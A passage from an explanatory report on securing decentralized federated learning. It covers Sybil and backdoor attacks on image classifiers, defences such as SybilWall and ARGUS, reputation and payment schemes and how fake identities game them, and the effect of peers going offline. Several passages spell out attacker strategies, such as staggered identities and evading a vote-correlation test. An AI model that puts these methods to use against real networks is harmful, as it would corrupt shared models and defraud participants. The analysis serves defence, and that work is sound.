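- In a sparse attack, there are few links to Sybils and they are far apart, so gossip may not bring a match in time. SybilWall relies on the Sybils' influence fading as honest peers further away keep training and averaging.

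### What SybilWall stopped and what it let through

Werthenbach and Pouwelse simulated 99 honest peers with at most eight links each. The peers had non-IID data from one of four datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers or small photographs. The Sybils either swapped two labels or planted a backdoor, which makes the model assign the attacker's chosen label to any image containing a hidden pattern.

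The SybilWall paper compares its method with plain averaging, FoolsGold, Krum, Multi-Krum and the median on images of clothing. With an average of one Sybil link per honest peer, SybilWall and some of the other rules stopped the label-swapping attack, and SybilWall had the highest accuracy. With four links per peer, most of the rules failed, while SybilWall and FoolsGold were almost unaffected. SybilWall was the only method that was among the best in every test, though it didn't win all of them.

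Adding Sybils gave honest peers more matches to find and made both attacks on SybilWall less successful. Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested this on digits by varying the average number of Sybil links per honest peer from 0.1 to 2. With at most eight links per peer, that takes at least two Sybils at the low end and 25 at the high end. This removes the usual advantage of a Sybil attack, but an attacker then does better with only a few identities, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse acknowledge that SybilWall can't stop a lone poisoner. Adding a median step made the system more resistant but less accurate.

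The backdoor was harder to stop than the swapped labels. Its success rate rose slowly throughout the 1,450 rounds of training. Honest peers with correctly labelled images of the two classes can counteract swapped labels, but no honest peer has images with the attacker's hidden pattern. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest stopping training once accuracy levels off, because the backdoor takes longer to develop, but a network that has to keep learning from new data cannot do this.

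Label swapping succeeded more often when peers' data differed more, because fewer peers then had images of the two swapped classes. It was also more successful against the more complex models used for house numbers and photographs.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Every honest peer must have at least one honest neighbour, and no peer may send different models to different neighbours. The attacker must also lack the computing power to train a separate model for each Sybil. Otherwise the Sybils could start from different averages and end up with different models. Werthenbach and Pouwelse say that click farms, which run many devices to fake online activity, would break this assumption. SybilWall also doesn't filter out the parts of a model that hardly affect its results, so Sybils might vary those parts.

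### Where the Sybils are in the network

In a peer-to-peer network, the Sybils' share of all identities is a poor measure of their influence. Suppose two of the ten clinics on the ring send bad models. If they are neighbours, such as G and H, only F and I receive a bad model directly. If they are C and H, four honest clinics do. C and H also split the honest clinics into two groups, so anything one group learns must pass through a bad clinic to reach the other.

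Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, turned this idea into a measure of exposure:

Φ = (1 / |H|) · Σᵢ Σₖ Σₜ (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ

Here i runs over the honest peers, k over the bad ones and t over the rounds. |H| is the number of honest peers, and (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ is the share of peer k's model in peer i's after t rounds of averaging. In the first round on the ring, bad clinics at G and H give an exposure of 2 × ⅓ / 8, or 0.08. At C and H, they give 4 × ⅓ / 8, or 0.17.

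Gabrielli and Tolomei tested the measure on six kinds of network, each with 50 peers, five of them bad. The bad peers reduced accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points when placed at random and 21 points when placed to maximise exposure.

Position made a much bigger difference to backdoors in tests of BALANCE, a defence in which each peer rejects models too far from its own. With four bad peers out of 20, Gabrielli and Tolomei first used the positions from BALANCE's original evaluation. The backdoor worked 39.2 per cent of the time on a random network and 16.0 per cent on a ring. When they moved the four to positions that favoured the attack, it worked 99.8 per cent of the time on the random network and 82.4 per cent on the ring. In some cases BALANCE did worse than plain averaging.

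The bad peers in this study are existing participants that an attacker has taken over. Sybils would first have to get other peers to accept links to them, which is easy only where peers connect to strangers. The results suggest that if Sybils can choose their links freely, as Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume, a defence tested with attackers in arbitrary positions may be much less effective than the tests indicate. Sybils can also take up links that honest peers need. According to *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), robust methods for sparse networks depend on a highly connected graph, because honest peers have to stay connected to one another.

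### Asking a suspect's other neighbours

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues' 2025 survey still recommends FoolsGold and similar checks against Sybils. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to backdoors in peer-to-peer networks. Its system, ARGUS, addresses the problem that a single peer sees too little, although it isn't designed for Sybils.

In ARGUS, each peer tests the models it receives on a few of its own images. It searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer to every image. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours, which received the same model, what they found. A real backdoor leads them all to similar patterns. An honest model trained on unusual data can also produce a suspicious pattern, but then each neighbour finds a different, random-looking one. The peer rejects the model only if enough neighbours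 report a pattern similar to its own.

Biswas and colleagues tested ARGUS on networks of 16 peers, including two attackers, in which each peer had three neighbours. On small photographs, with data that differed greatly between peers, the backdoor worked 78.0 per cent of the time without a defence, 17.8 per cent with Multi-Krum and 6.9 per cent with ARGUS. When peers relied only on their own tests, they rejected 82 per cent of all updates. When they asked their neighbours, they rejected 14 per cent, about the same as an ideal defence that knows who the attackers are. A clinic like D would benefit most, because its honest models are the most likely to raise false alarms.

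This protection relies on ARGUS's assumption that every peer, including an attacker, has more honest neighbours than the number of confirmations needed to reject a model. Biswas and colleagues' attackers covered for one another, but there were only a few of them. If most of a Sybil's neighbours are also Sybils, they can all report that its model is clean, and a lone honest peer that suspects the model will have to accept it. ARGUS also looks only for small patterns in images, so it would miss other kinds of backdoor.

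All of these methods look for harmful or duplicated models, and a Sybil doesn't have to send either. Suppose G divides its 5,000 X-rays among four identities and honestly trains a model for each. The updates would differ because they come from different images, and they couldn't be told apart from those of four small clinics with similar patients. With equal weights, G would have four times as much influence over the model as a peer with one identity, and four reputations to use when voting or rating other peers.

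## Can reputation scores withstand fake identities?

If G trains honestly under four names, its models don't reveal that the names belong to one party, so protection has to come from how peers treat the names. Peers could try to establish that each name belongs to a different party, or they could accept that some names are fake and design scores that make extra names worth little. Most of the theory on both approaches comes from research on file sharing and online marketplaces, but it applies here because the arguments depend on who can create names and who vouches for whom.

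### What peers can find out about identities

A peer that knows others only through their messages can learn who they are from an authority it trusts, its own tests, or other peers. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analyses how much a peer can learn from tests and recommendations when there is no authority. The paper's model favours the defenders by assuming that every message arrives and nobody can forge another party's signature.

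Two identities can prove directly that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles within the same minute. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

- A party with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest peer can pass as 50 peers, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest to pass.
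- A peer has to test all identities at the same moment. Otherwise one machine can solve the puzzle for one name, then for the next, without end.
- If a peer admits anyone whom q accepted identities vouch for, a party that already holds q accepted identities can bring in as many more as it likes.
- All the peers have to run their tests at the same time. If they don't, even the weakest party can obtain c / q identities (rounded down), where c is the number of honest peers.

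In a hypothetical network, nine honest clinics admit any identity with three vouchers. On Monday, G passes the tests of A, B and C under the name G1. On Tuesday it passes those of D, E and F as G2, and on Wednesday those of H, I and J as G3. Each name now has three vouchers, so all nine clinics accept all three. The three names can then vouch for a fourth, a fifth and so on without limit.

Tests of disk space can run for longer than tests of computing power. A peer gives each identity a large file of random data and keeps asking for excerpts, so a party with ten identities has to keep storing ten files. But the test only works if the files fill most of a peer's disk, which leaves little room for training data such as X-rays.

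Without an authority, peers can tell identities apart only if they all have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at once, and each identity needs more peers to vouch for it than there are bad parties. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in any large network. They are a poor fit for DFL, where a hospital group may have hundreds of times the computing power of a village practice, and a clinic may be offline during the test.

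Some systems that seem to work without an authority depend on a hidden one. For example, a network that identifies peers by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses. Douceur warned that a seemingly unrelated change in addressing can undo this protection against fake identities.

### The price newcomers pay

When new names are freely available, a party with a bad record can drop its name and rejoin under another, even if each party uses only one name at a time. This is called whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how much this harms a community.

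In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. After each round a fraction α of the players leave, and new players replace them.

Players who can't change names can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If names can be changed freely, a cheater can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could agree to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single accidental error would end all cooperation.

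A sturdier convention makes newcomers pay dues: established players cheat them some of the time, and the newcomers put up with it. With a tenth of the players leaving each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58 per cent of the time to make changing names unprofitable. A newcomer's first round then brings it −0.05 on average, while an established player gets 1.06 per round. The average over all players is

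1 − α / (2 − α)

which is about 0.95 here, compared with 1 when names are fixed. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning alone) does appreciably better. The proof requires α to be below 0.3, the population to be large, and players to make occasional mistakes.

The loss in the example is only 5 per cent, but honest newcomers bear it, and the community cannot spare them without also sparing the cheats. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* reaches a similar result by analysing which strategies remain stable when whitewashers appear. Players who judge others by their record defeat whitewashers only if they seldom cooperate with strangers, which leaves everyone worse off.

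Trust systems for DFL face the same choice. OpenCLAW-Nexus gives every new name a score of 0.5. The unreliable peers in its tests ended up below 0.40, so they would have raised their scores by rejoining under new names. The Purdue sharing scheme starts newcomers at zero, which removes this incentive but also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee, which would let a network trust newcomers from the start. But a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest players who are poor. Full cooperation returns if each person can get only one lasting name, but somebody then has to issue the names and check that nobody gets two.

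### Praise, slander and names held in reserve

A party that uses several identities at once can have them rate one another, or rate others falsely. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) call such ratings phantom feedback.

In RepuNet, which can combine a peer's own ratings with other peers' reports, the reports can decide whether a peer is rejected. With the settings of the earlier example (a 70 per cent weight for A's own rating, and rejection below 0.6), they can do so only if A's own rating is between 0.43 and 0.86.

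Honest peers in one RepuNet test scored around 0.80, which is low enough for false reports to get their models rejected. If peer A rates peer B at 0.80, one honest neighbour agrees, and six fake identities (Sybils) report zero, B's total score falls to 0.59 and A discards B's model. The same Sybils could also get A to accept a model from a poisoner it had rated at 0.48 by reporting a score of 1 for the poisoner.

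A could ignore all negative reports, which would stop the slander but also shut out honest warnings. The loss may be small where peers can easily change names, because a peer that attracts enough warnings can escape them by doing so. Praise doesn't have this weakness, because a peer that changes its name loses its praise. For the same reason, Friedman and Resnick's dues reward a good record instead of punishing a bad one.

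Extra names also help a party that builds up a good record and then abuses it. Under OpenCLAW-Nexus's formula, a new name that trains well for five rounds reaches 0.87. If it then sends bad updates, its score falls to 0.74, 0.64, 0.56 and, after the fourth, just under 0.50. The name now scores lower than a new one would, so the party replaces it and starts again. A party with nine names staggered across this cycle could have four of them misbehaving in every round, all with scores above 0.5 when they send their updates. Because the cycle takes only nine rounds, forgetting old evidence faster would not help much. It would lower the scores of misbehaving names sooner, but it would also let new names build up good scores sooner.

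How much this matters depends on how much harm one bad round can do. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) points out that misbehaviour can do far more harm than the earlier good behaviour did good. A computer that stores someone's backup for a year contributes a little disk space, but if it then deletes the backup, the owner may lose everything. A backdoor planted in a medical model would be similar.

### Why a score can't treat all names alike

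*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that a formula for combining ratings cannot be Sybil-proof, or immune to fake identities, if it treats all names alike, except when it ranks everybody equally. The paper represents a community as a graph, in which a link from one peer to another shows how far the first trusts the second. A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that swapping names changes nothing. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them, is symmetric and therefore not Sybil-proof.

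For example, suppose clinics A, B and C trust one another fully, and nobody trusts G. G creates G1, G2 and G3, which also trust one another fully. The graph now contains two identical triangles, so a symmetric function must give G1 the same score as A. G has moved from last place to joint first without contributing anything. Copying the honest network works equally well on larger graphs. Loiseau (2016) adds in *Network Economics* that the theorem holds even if the attacker can create only one extra identity.

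A newcomer to the ledger system described earlier, with its two rival camps, is in much the same position.

The theorem covers scores computed from ratings, not a clinic's own tests of the updates it receives. If D has exchanged models with A and found them useful, D is no longer in the newcomer's position, because it has a link to one triangle and none to the other. A score that starts from D's own links can use that difference, but clinic F may get different scores by starting from its own. A single reputation that everyone reads from a ledger can't be Sybil-proof unless the system names some peers as trusted from the start.

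### Scores that start from one's own contacts

The best-known score of this kind uses maximum flow. It treats each trust link as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust. Peer A's score for another peer is the most water that could flow from A to that peer.

Suppose A trusts B with 4 units and G with 1, and B trusts G with 2. A can send G 1 unit directly and 2 through B, so G scores 3 and B scores 4. Now suppose G creates 100 Sybils and declares enormous trust in each. Trust from A can reach them only through G, which receives only 3 units, so no Sybil can score more than 3, even if the Sybils also declare trust in each other.

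Loiseau calls this property value-Sybil-proof, meaning that none of an attacker's identities can score more than the attacker would have scored alone. He adds that maximum flow does not protect the ranking, although Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) state that it does in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. A simple example supports Loiseau. If A trusts G with 3 and F with 2, and G trusts F with 2, then A's scores are 4 for F and 3 for G. If G withdraws its trust in F, F drops to 2 and G overtakes it.

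PathRank, a score that uses only the best single path of trust to each peer, avoids this problem. If F's best path runs through G, then G already ranks at least as high as F and doesn't need to overtake it. If the path doesn't run through G, G can't damage it.

Maximum flow has a more serious weakness when A acts on many scores at once. A calculates the flow to each Sybil separately, so each of the 100 can score 3 at the same time, giving them a total of 300 against B's 4. If A uses the scores to weight votes or an average, the Sybils decide the result. If A serves every peer whose score is above 2, it will serve all 100.

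Stannat and colleagues therefore compare the total gain of all the identities with what the attacker would have earned if those identities were merged into one. In the example the ratio is 300 to 3, and it grows without limit as G adds identities. They call such an attack strongly beneficial. They consider a score good if this ratio stays finite, so that anyone who wants to take without limit must also contribute without limit.

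Counting the attacker's work this way also led Stannat and colleagues to correct an earlier theorem. In 2011, Seuken and Parkes had argued that any score with three reasonable-looking properties lets an attacker obtain service for no work. Stannat and colleagues pointed out that the attacker in the proof had done some work for an honest peer to gain its first link. Once that work is included, the theorem no longer holds, as Seuken and Parkes agreed. Stannat and colleagues then proved new impossibility results for scores that respond to reported work in certain ways, so the problem remains for those scores.

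Limiting the total score isn't enough either. A version of PageRank scores each peer by the share of time that random walks from the scoring peer spend there. The shares add up to one, however many Sybils exist. But an attacker can create a single Sybil and declare very strong links to and from it. Walks that reach the pair get stuck going back and forth between them, which raises the attacker's rank and brings it more service.

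Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, accept that Sybils will gain something and aim to limit the amount. Their score also uses random walks from the scoring peer, with three kinds of decay:

- Each walk has a fixed chance of ending at every step. With a chance of 20 per cent, a walk that enters a group of Sybils makes five visits there on average at most, whether the group has two members or 2,000.
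- Peers that walks can reach only through one other peer lose part of their score, because a group of Sybils behind a single attacker looks like this.
- Scores fade over time, so a peer has to go on contributing to keep its score.

The decay for peers behind a single contact can lower the scores of honest peers in a sparse network. On the full ring of clinics, A has two routes to every other clinic. If J goes offline, A can reach clinics C to I only through B, so their scores drop even though they are honest.

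*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* offers a stronger guarantee. Its protocol lets honest users interact reliably while limiting the damage each malicious user can do. This holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes, so it could suit a clinic like D, whose idea of a useful model differs from the others'. But the limit applies to each user, so it probably gives little protection if one party can register as a thousand users.

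All these scores assume that Sybils can't easily earn trust from honest peers. Loiseau's definition of a Sybil attack lets an attacker divide the trust it receives among its names, but not increase it. In DFL the links would come from the measurements described earlier. If G sends copied models under four names and each passes the similarity check, each name earns trust from honest peers, and a flow-based score will pass that trust on. The same happens if G trains honestly under all four names, using part of its data for each.

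### Several names for one contribution

Splitting a contribution across several names may not harm the model, but it can bring in extra money. The reward scheme mentioned earlier pays the same amount for every update above a quality threshold, so G gets paid once for each name. If €1,000 is split equally among the ten clinics' names, G gets €100 under one name and about €308 under four, since there are then 13 names in total.

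Paying each participant its Shapley value, a measure from game theory, looks fairer. The Shapley value is the average amount a participant adds to the model's value when it joins, taken over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. Participants with equally useful data get equal pay, and the payments add up to the model's full value.

This method rewards a participant for submitting the same update under several names. Suppose A and G hold equivalent X-rays, and either set alone is enough to train a model worth €90. Whoever joins first adds €90 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each €45. If G submits its update under two names, the €90 is split equally among three apparent participants and G receives €60. With nine names, G receives €81.

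G can also gain without copying. Suppose a model is worth €100 times the square root of the amount of data, and A and G each hold one unit. The model is then worth €141, and each gets €71. If G puts half its data under each of two names, its total rises to €77 and A's falls to €64. Each extra image adds less value than the one before, so whoever joins first is paid most. With two of the three names, G comes first in two thirds of the possible joining orders instead of half.

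An alternative is to pay each name only for what the model would lose without it. G would then earn slightly less by splitting, €38 under two names instead of €41 under one. Copies earn nothing, because removing one copy leaves the other. But G could now harm D by copying D's update. The model would then lose nothing without D's own version, so D's pay would drop to zero.

| Payment rule | G divides its data among names | G sends one update under several names |
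|---|---|---|
| Equal pay for each name | Gains | Gains |
| Pay for each declared image | No change | Gains if nobody can check the number |
| Shapley value | Gains | Gains |
| Value lost without that name | Loses a little | Earns nothing, and can wipe out another peer's pay |

Penalties have similar problems. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* studies systems in which participants pledge one deposit to several services and lose some of it if they misbehave. A participant can split its deposit among fake identities and then misbehave with one of them or with several. The paper proves that no rule for confiscating deposits prevents both attacks.

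### 300 Sybils against OpenCLAW-Nexus

Jia and colleagues tested how well OpenCLAW-Nexus's reputation-weighted vote on new models withstands Sybils. The attacker could create identities freely, each starting with a reputation of 0.5. They measured how often the vote agreed with the correct verdict on the public benchmark, and compared their system with one that makes each new identity solve a computing puzzle (proof of work) and one that weights votes by a fixed initial deposit (stake).

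| How the system limits Sybils | Correct decisions with 300 Sybils |
|---|---|
| Reputation | 84.2% |
| Proof of work | 62.8% |
| Stake | 47.6% |

The proof-of-work system was a weak baseline. It doesn't require identities to solve its five-second puzzle at the same time, so one machine can create 300 identities in 25 minutes, as Douceur's second limit describes.

The contribution of the scores themselves is easy to check. Proven honest peers score about 0.85, so 1,000 of them have a total weight of 850. The 300 Sybils have a weight of 150, or 15 per cent of the vote. With one vote per identity they would have 23 per cent. (Jia and colleagues call 300 Sybils 30 per cent of the network, which doesn't fit the 1,000 honest nodes in the caption of their results chart.)

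A new model needs 67 per cent of the vote, so Sybils can block it if they hold more than 33 per cent. If newcomers could vote at once, an attacker would need about 840 Sybils to do this, compared with about 490 if every vote counted equally. Weighting votes by reputation therefore raises the number by a factor of 1.7 (0.85 divided by 0.5). The attacker could create the extra Sybils by solving five-second puzzles for about another half an hour.

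An attacker may need even fewer than 840 Sybils, because the scores come from training and only 200 of the 1,000 machines in the main deployment train models. If the other 800 kept their starting score of 0.5, about 560 Sybils would be enough.

The Sybils in the test held 15 per cent of the vote, too little to block anything alone, yet 16 per cent of decisions were wrong. Errors by honest voters are one possible reason. Suppose each honest voter recognises a good model 85 per cent of the time and every Sybil votes against it. The model gets 72 per cent of the vote and passes with reputation weights, but gets 65 per cent and fails with equal votes. A modest difference in weight can therefore change the outcome when the vote is close to the threshold. This may explain part of the gap in the results, but Jia and colleagues don't break down the errors.

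Scores give even less protection when the system averages updates, because it weights each peer by its score multiplied by its number of training examples. All peers in the test had 225 examples, but in a real deployment a newcomer could cancel out its lower score by declaring 1.7 times as many examples as it has.

OpenCLAW-Nexus has other safeguards that probably protect against fake identities better than the weights do. A new identity can't coordinate the averaging or take part in "high-quorum" votes for its first 100 cycles. The system also excludes peers from sensitive operations until it has enough evidence about them, which takes 12 rounds under its formula. The 100-cycle wait may not cover ordinary votes on new models, since their 67 per cent threshold is the lowest of the system's four.

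A patient attacker can meet both requirements. Waiting with many names is hardly more work than waiting with one, because 500 names can wait out the same 100 cycles at the same time. Five good rounds raise a new name's score to 0.87, and each name could earn them with a slightly altered copy of one honest update, since the benchmark test accepts copies. The system gives peers a ten-second task to check that they have the hardware they claim, but a single machine can do the task for one name after another unless the checks happen at the same time. Once its names have scores like everyone else's, the attacker needs about 490 of them to block a model, the same number as if every vote counted equally.

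Jia and colleagues add a statistical test that penalises peers whose votes match too closely, but honest peers' votes also match because they judge the same models on the same benchmark. In the deployment, pairs of evaluators agreed 82 per cent of the time. With 1,000 voters there are nearly 500,000 pairs, and a test with a one per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 5,000 of them by chance. An attacker can evade the test by having its fake identities vote honestly and independently on every model except the one it wants to block.

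## What happens to learning when honest peers come and go?

An attacker can keep fake identities online throughout a waiting period, but honest peers often go offline. In *Discount Yourself*, Wang, Xiao and Anagnostopoulos (2026) used FLASH, a public record of 1,000 smartphones, to measure how often phones could take part in training. Under the usual rule, a phone takes part only when its screen is off and it is charging and on Wi-Fi. Thirty per cent of the phones never met this rule. Those that met it at least 5 per cent of the time did so 18 per cent of the time on average, and their outages averaged 7.6 hours.

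The figures depend on the rule and on the length of the record. Wang and colleagues also used STUNner, a record of Android phones from 2015 and 2016. The averages in this table leave out phones that were available less than 5 per cent of the time:

| Record and rule | Time available | Average outage |
|---|---|---|
| FLASH: screen off, charging, on Wi-Fi | 18% | 7.6 hours |
| FLASH: the same, but charging not required | 38% | 2.8 hours |
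| STUNner: plugged in and on Wi-Fi, 50 hours | 18% | 8.6 hours |
| STUNner: the same, six days | 16% | 14.6 hours |

The six-day window allows for longer outages, which lasted up to 143 hours. A clinic's computer is probably online more of the time than a phone, so these figures are closer to a worst case for the ten clinics.

Without a server, two peers can exchange models only when both are online. If two phones were each available 18 per cent of the time, independently of each other, they would overlap for only 3 per cent, or about 47 minutes a day. Real phones tend to be available at similar hours, which increases the overlap. But when Wang and colleagues gave each phone about six neighbours, phones following the strict FLASH rule still found no neighbours online in 22 per cent of cases.

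### How absence shifts the model

Rizk, Yuan and Sayed (2025), in *Diffusion Learning with Partial Agent Participation and Local Updates*, analysed what a network without a server learns when peers drop in and out. In each round, peer k is online with probability qₖ. Online peers train for several steps and then average with whichever neighbours are online. The missing neighbours' share of the weight goes to the peer's own model. Offline peers keep their old models. On average, the models approach the one that minimises

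(1/K) · Σₖ qₖ · Jₖ(w)

where K is the number of peers and Jₖ(w) is the error of model w on peer k's data. Each peer therefore counts in proportion to the time it spends online.

Take the earlier example, in which the ideal value of a parameter is 10 for D, the children's clinic, and 0 for the other nine. If the error grows with the square of the distance from each clinic's ideal, the parameter settles at the weighted average:

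| Who is online | Where the parameter settles |
|---|---|
| All ten, always | 1.0 |
| All ten, half the time | 1.0 |
| A half the time, the others always | 1.05 |
| D half the time, the others always | 0.53 |
| D 18% of the time, the others always | 0.20 |
| D never | 0 |

Random absence slows training, but it changes the goal of training only when some clinics are absent more often than others. D's absence then changes the goal much more than A's. The bias is worst when a clinic's availability is correlated with its data, for example if children's clinics close at weekends. Permanent departure is the extreme case, in which a clinic's weight falls to zero.

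Rizk and colleagues assume that each peer's chance of being online stays the same from round to round. If availability instead depends on the time of day, as with McMahan and colleagues' American and British phones, the model shifts towards the data of whichever peers are online.

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in training with a server. Wang and Ji (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Federated Learning with Arbitrary Client Participation*, proved convergence for many participation patterns, including some that aren't random. Their algorithm amplifies the model's changes once every several rounds. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) covers servers that don't know how often each client is available. It proves that for convex error functions, where every local low point is also the lowest point overall, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds.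 In its experiments, averaging without correction beat common methods that reweight clients, even when the server knew how often each client took part.

A peer could try to make up for its absence by taking larger training steps when it is online. Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of this without a server, in which returning peers doubled their updates, and found that the doubling lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

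### Does training still converge?

Zehtabi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Sporadic Federated Learning*, proved convergence for networks in which both training and communication are irregular. In each round, every peer has its own probability of training and every link has its own probability of carrying models, and these probabilities can change over time. For bowl-shaped (strongly convex) error functions and a constant learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round until it reaches a floor. Part of the upper limit on that floor is proportional to

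(1 − d) · δ²

Here d is the lowest training probability of any peer, and δ measures how far the peers' data pull the model in different directions. The least active peer sets this term for the whole network. If one peer trains in 18 per cent of rounds, 1 − d is 0.82, even if the others never miss a round.

The limit can overstate the error. If every peer trains in half the rounds, the formula from Rizk and colleagues gives no bias, but this term stays at half its maximum. Zehtabi and colleagues give conditions under which a learning rate that shrinks over time removes the remaining error. If some peers are always online less than others, smaller steps can't be enough on their own, because they favour the frequent peers' data just as large steps do.

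Their proof requires that every link in the network keeps coming back, however rarely, and that the peers' decisions about whether to train are uncorrelated. The first condition fails if a peer leaves permanently. The second fails if phones train only while charging, because their owners all unplug them in the morning.

Letting peers skip rounds can also save time. In simulations with ten peers and non-IID data, Zehtabi and colleagues' method improved accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent for the same simulated delay, compared with methods that made slow peers train or communicate on a fixed schedule.

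Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Gossip Learning in the Presence of Node Inaccessibility*, concluded more pessimistically that a network with absent peers never reaches the best model, even with a shrinking learning rate. They had in mind agricultural drones, which lose contact when they fly out of range but continue to train on their own data. They also concluded that the gap from the best model grows with the number of absent peers and the length of their absence. But their theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, which doesn't prove that a gap must remain. The limit also multiplies the starting error in each round by 2(1 − μη), where μ measures the curvature of the error function and η is the learning rate. As η shrinks, this factor approaches 2 and the limit grows without end. Rizk and colleagues' result is better evidence of a lasting bias because it identifies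 the model that training approaches.

### Why a returning peer usually has the stalest model

A server replaces a returning client's old model with the current one. Liu and colleagues point out that without a server, the peer keeps its outdated model and merges it with its neighbours' models. If clinic A returns after ten rounds, its old model sets back A's average, and also those of B and J, because A shares the model with them.

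B and J have usually been training in the meantime, so A's own model is the stalest of the three. In Wang and colleagues' simulations with real phone records, a returning peer's model was older than every online neighbour's in 85 to 93 per cent of returns. The figure was only 37 per cent when each peer was offline in a random 60 per cent of rounds. Absences were then short, averaging 2.5 rounds, and the neighbours' models were often just as stale.

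Sharing an outdated model can do more harm than sharing nothing. In one test where peers were unavailable 80 per cent of the time, accuracy under plain averaging fell by 8.4 points when unavailable peers went completely offline, and by 11.6 points when they couldn't train but still sent out their frozen models. It fell by only 4.5 points when they could train but not communicate, so a clinic that loses its connection should keep training.

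### Discounting one's own model

Liu and colleagues suggested giving an outdated model less weight when its owner returns. Other rules already did this for models that a peer receives, but left the weight of its own model unchanged. Wang and colleagues discount every model in the average, including the peer's own:

wⱼ = γ^(sⱼ − s_min) / Σₖ γ^(sₖ − s_min)

In the simplest version, sⱼ is the number of rounds since model j last trained, s_min is the lowest such number among the models being averaged, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, each extra round of staleness halves a model's weight before the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

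Suppose a peer has missed ten rounds and has four fresh neighbours. Plain averaging gives its own model a weight of 0.2. With the discount, the weight falls to 0.5¹⁰ / (4 + 0.5¹⁰), or about 0.0002, so the peer almost entirely replaces its model with the average of its neighbours' models. A rule that discounts only received models would leave the weight at 0.2, because the neighbours' models are fresh. If all the models are equally stale, the formula weights them equally, as in plain averaging.

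Wang and colleagues compare each average with the model the network would have reached if nobody had gone offline. They assume that each peer's model equals the network's state when that peer last trained, plus a random deviation. The deviations are uncorrelated and have the same typical size σ. The network's state keeps changing, so its distance from any past state grows without limit.

Under these assumptions, they proved that the error of a returning peer's average grows without bound if the peer gives its own model at least as much weight as each neighbour's. When the state moves in random steps, the expected squared error after τ missed rounds is at least

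σ² · (1 + ρτ) / (m + 1)²

where m is the number of neighbours online and ρ is the squared error that one missed round adds, relative to σ². The proof allows no negative weights. It covers plain averaging and every rule that discounts only the neighbours.

With the discount, the error stays bounded. The table uses their exact formulas for a peer with four fresh neighbours, with ρ = 1 and γ = 0.5. An error of 1 is that of a single fresh model:

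| Rounds missed | Error with plain averaging | Error with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 4.20 | 0.25 |

After 100 missed rounds, a peer that used plain averaging would do worse than one that simply copied a neighbour.

The "unbounded" result applies to a network that never stops changing. In practice, the model changes less each round as training nears its end, so the error from an old model would level off. The theory also treats differences between peers as random noise, but D's model differs because its patients are children, and averaging that difference away loses useful information. The theorems cover only the error of a single average, and Wang and colleagues have not proved that training with these weights converges.

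### Lag that training doesn't remove

Counting the rounds since a model last trained can miss staleness. Suppose clinic A returns to the ring after missing ten rounds, and every clinic uses plain averaging. A and its neighbours B and J each give A's old model a weight of one third, and then all three train. By this measure, all three models now count as fresh, but each still lacks part of the progress A missed.

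Wang and colleagues use the term "effective lag" for how far behind a model is. A peer's lag grows by 1 for every round it spends offline. When it is online, its new lag is the weighted average of the lags of the models it combines. In the example, A, B and J each end up with a lag of 10/3 rounds. The total is still ten, because plain averaging with these weights spreads lag through the network without reducing it. In the next round, C picks up a lag of about 1.1 from B. If the clinics had discounted models by lag with γ = 0.5, A's old model would have had a weight of about 0.0005, and all three lags would be close to zero.

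Tracking lag adds one number to each message, although it relies on peers to report that number honestly.

### How much accuracy the discount recovers

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 peers with about six neighbours each, learning to recognise photographs or handwritten characters over 300 rounds. They combined three datasets with eight patterns of absence, three of them from real phone records, and ran each combination five times. They measured each peer's accuracy on data like its own. The table shows the average change compared with plain averaging:

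| Rule | Gain in accuracy (points) | Runs improved, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount only neighbours' models, by age | 1.0 | 113 |
| Discount all models, by age | 2.4 | 120 |
| Discount all models, by lag | 3.5 | 118 |
| Use only models within one round of the lowest lag | 4.0 | 119 |

The best rule replaces the gradual discount with a sharp cut-off, and a peer drops its own model entirely if that model is too stale. This recovered 56 to 60 per cent of the accuracy that absences had cost. An older rule called limited merging, which counts a model's updates and drops models that are too far behind, gained 3.8 points, and the tests can't distinguish it from the new rule. Wang and colleagues argue for their rule on theoretical grounds, because an update count can miss lag that a model has picked up from others.

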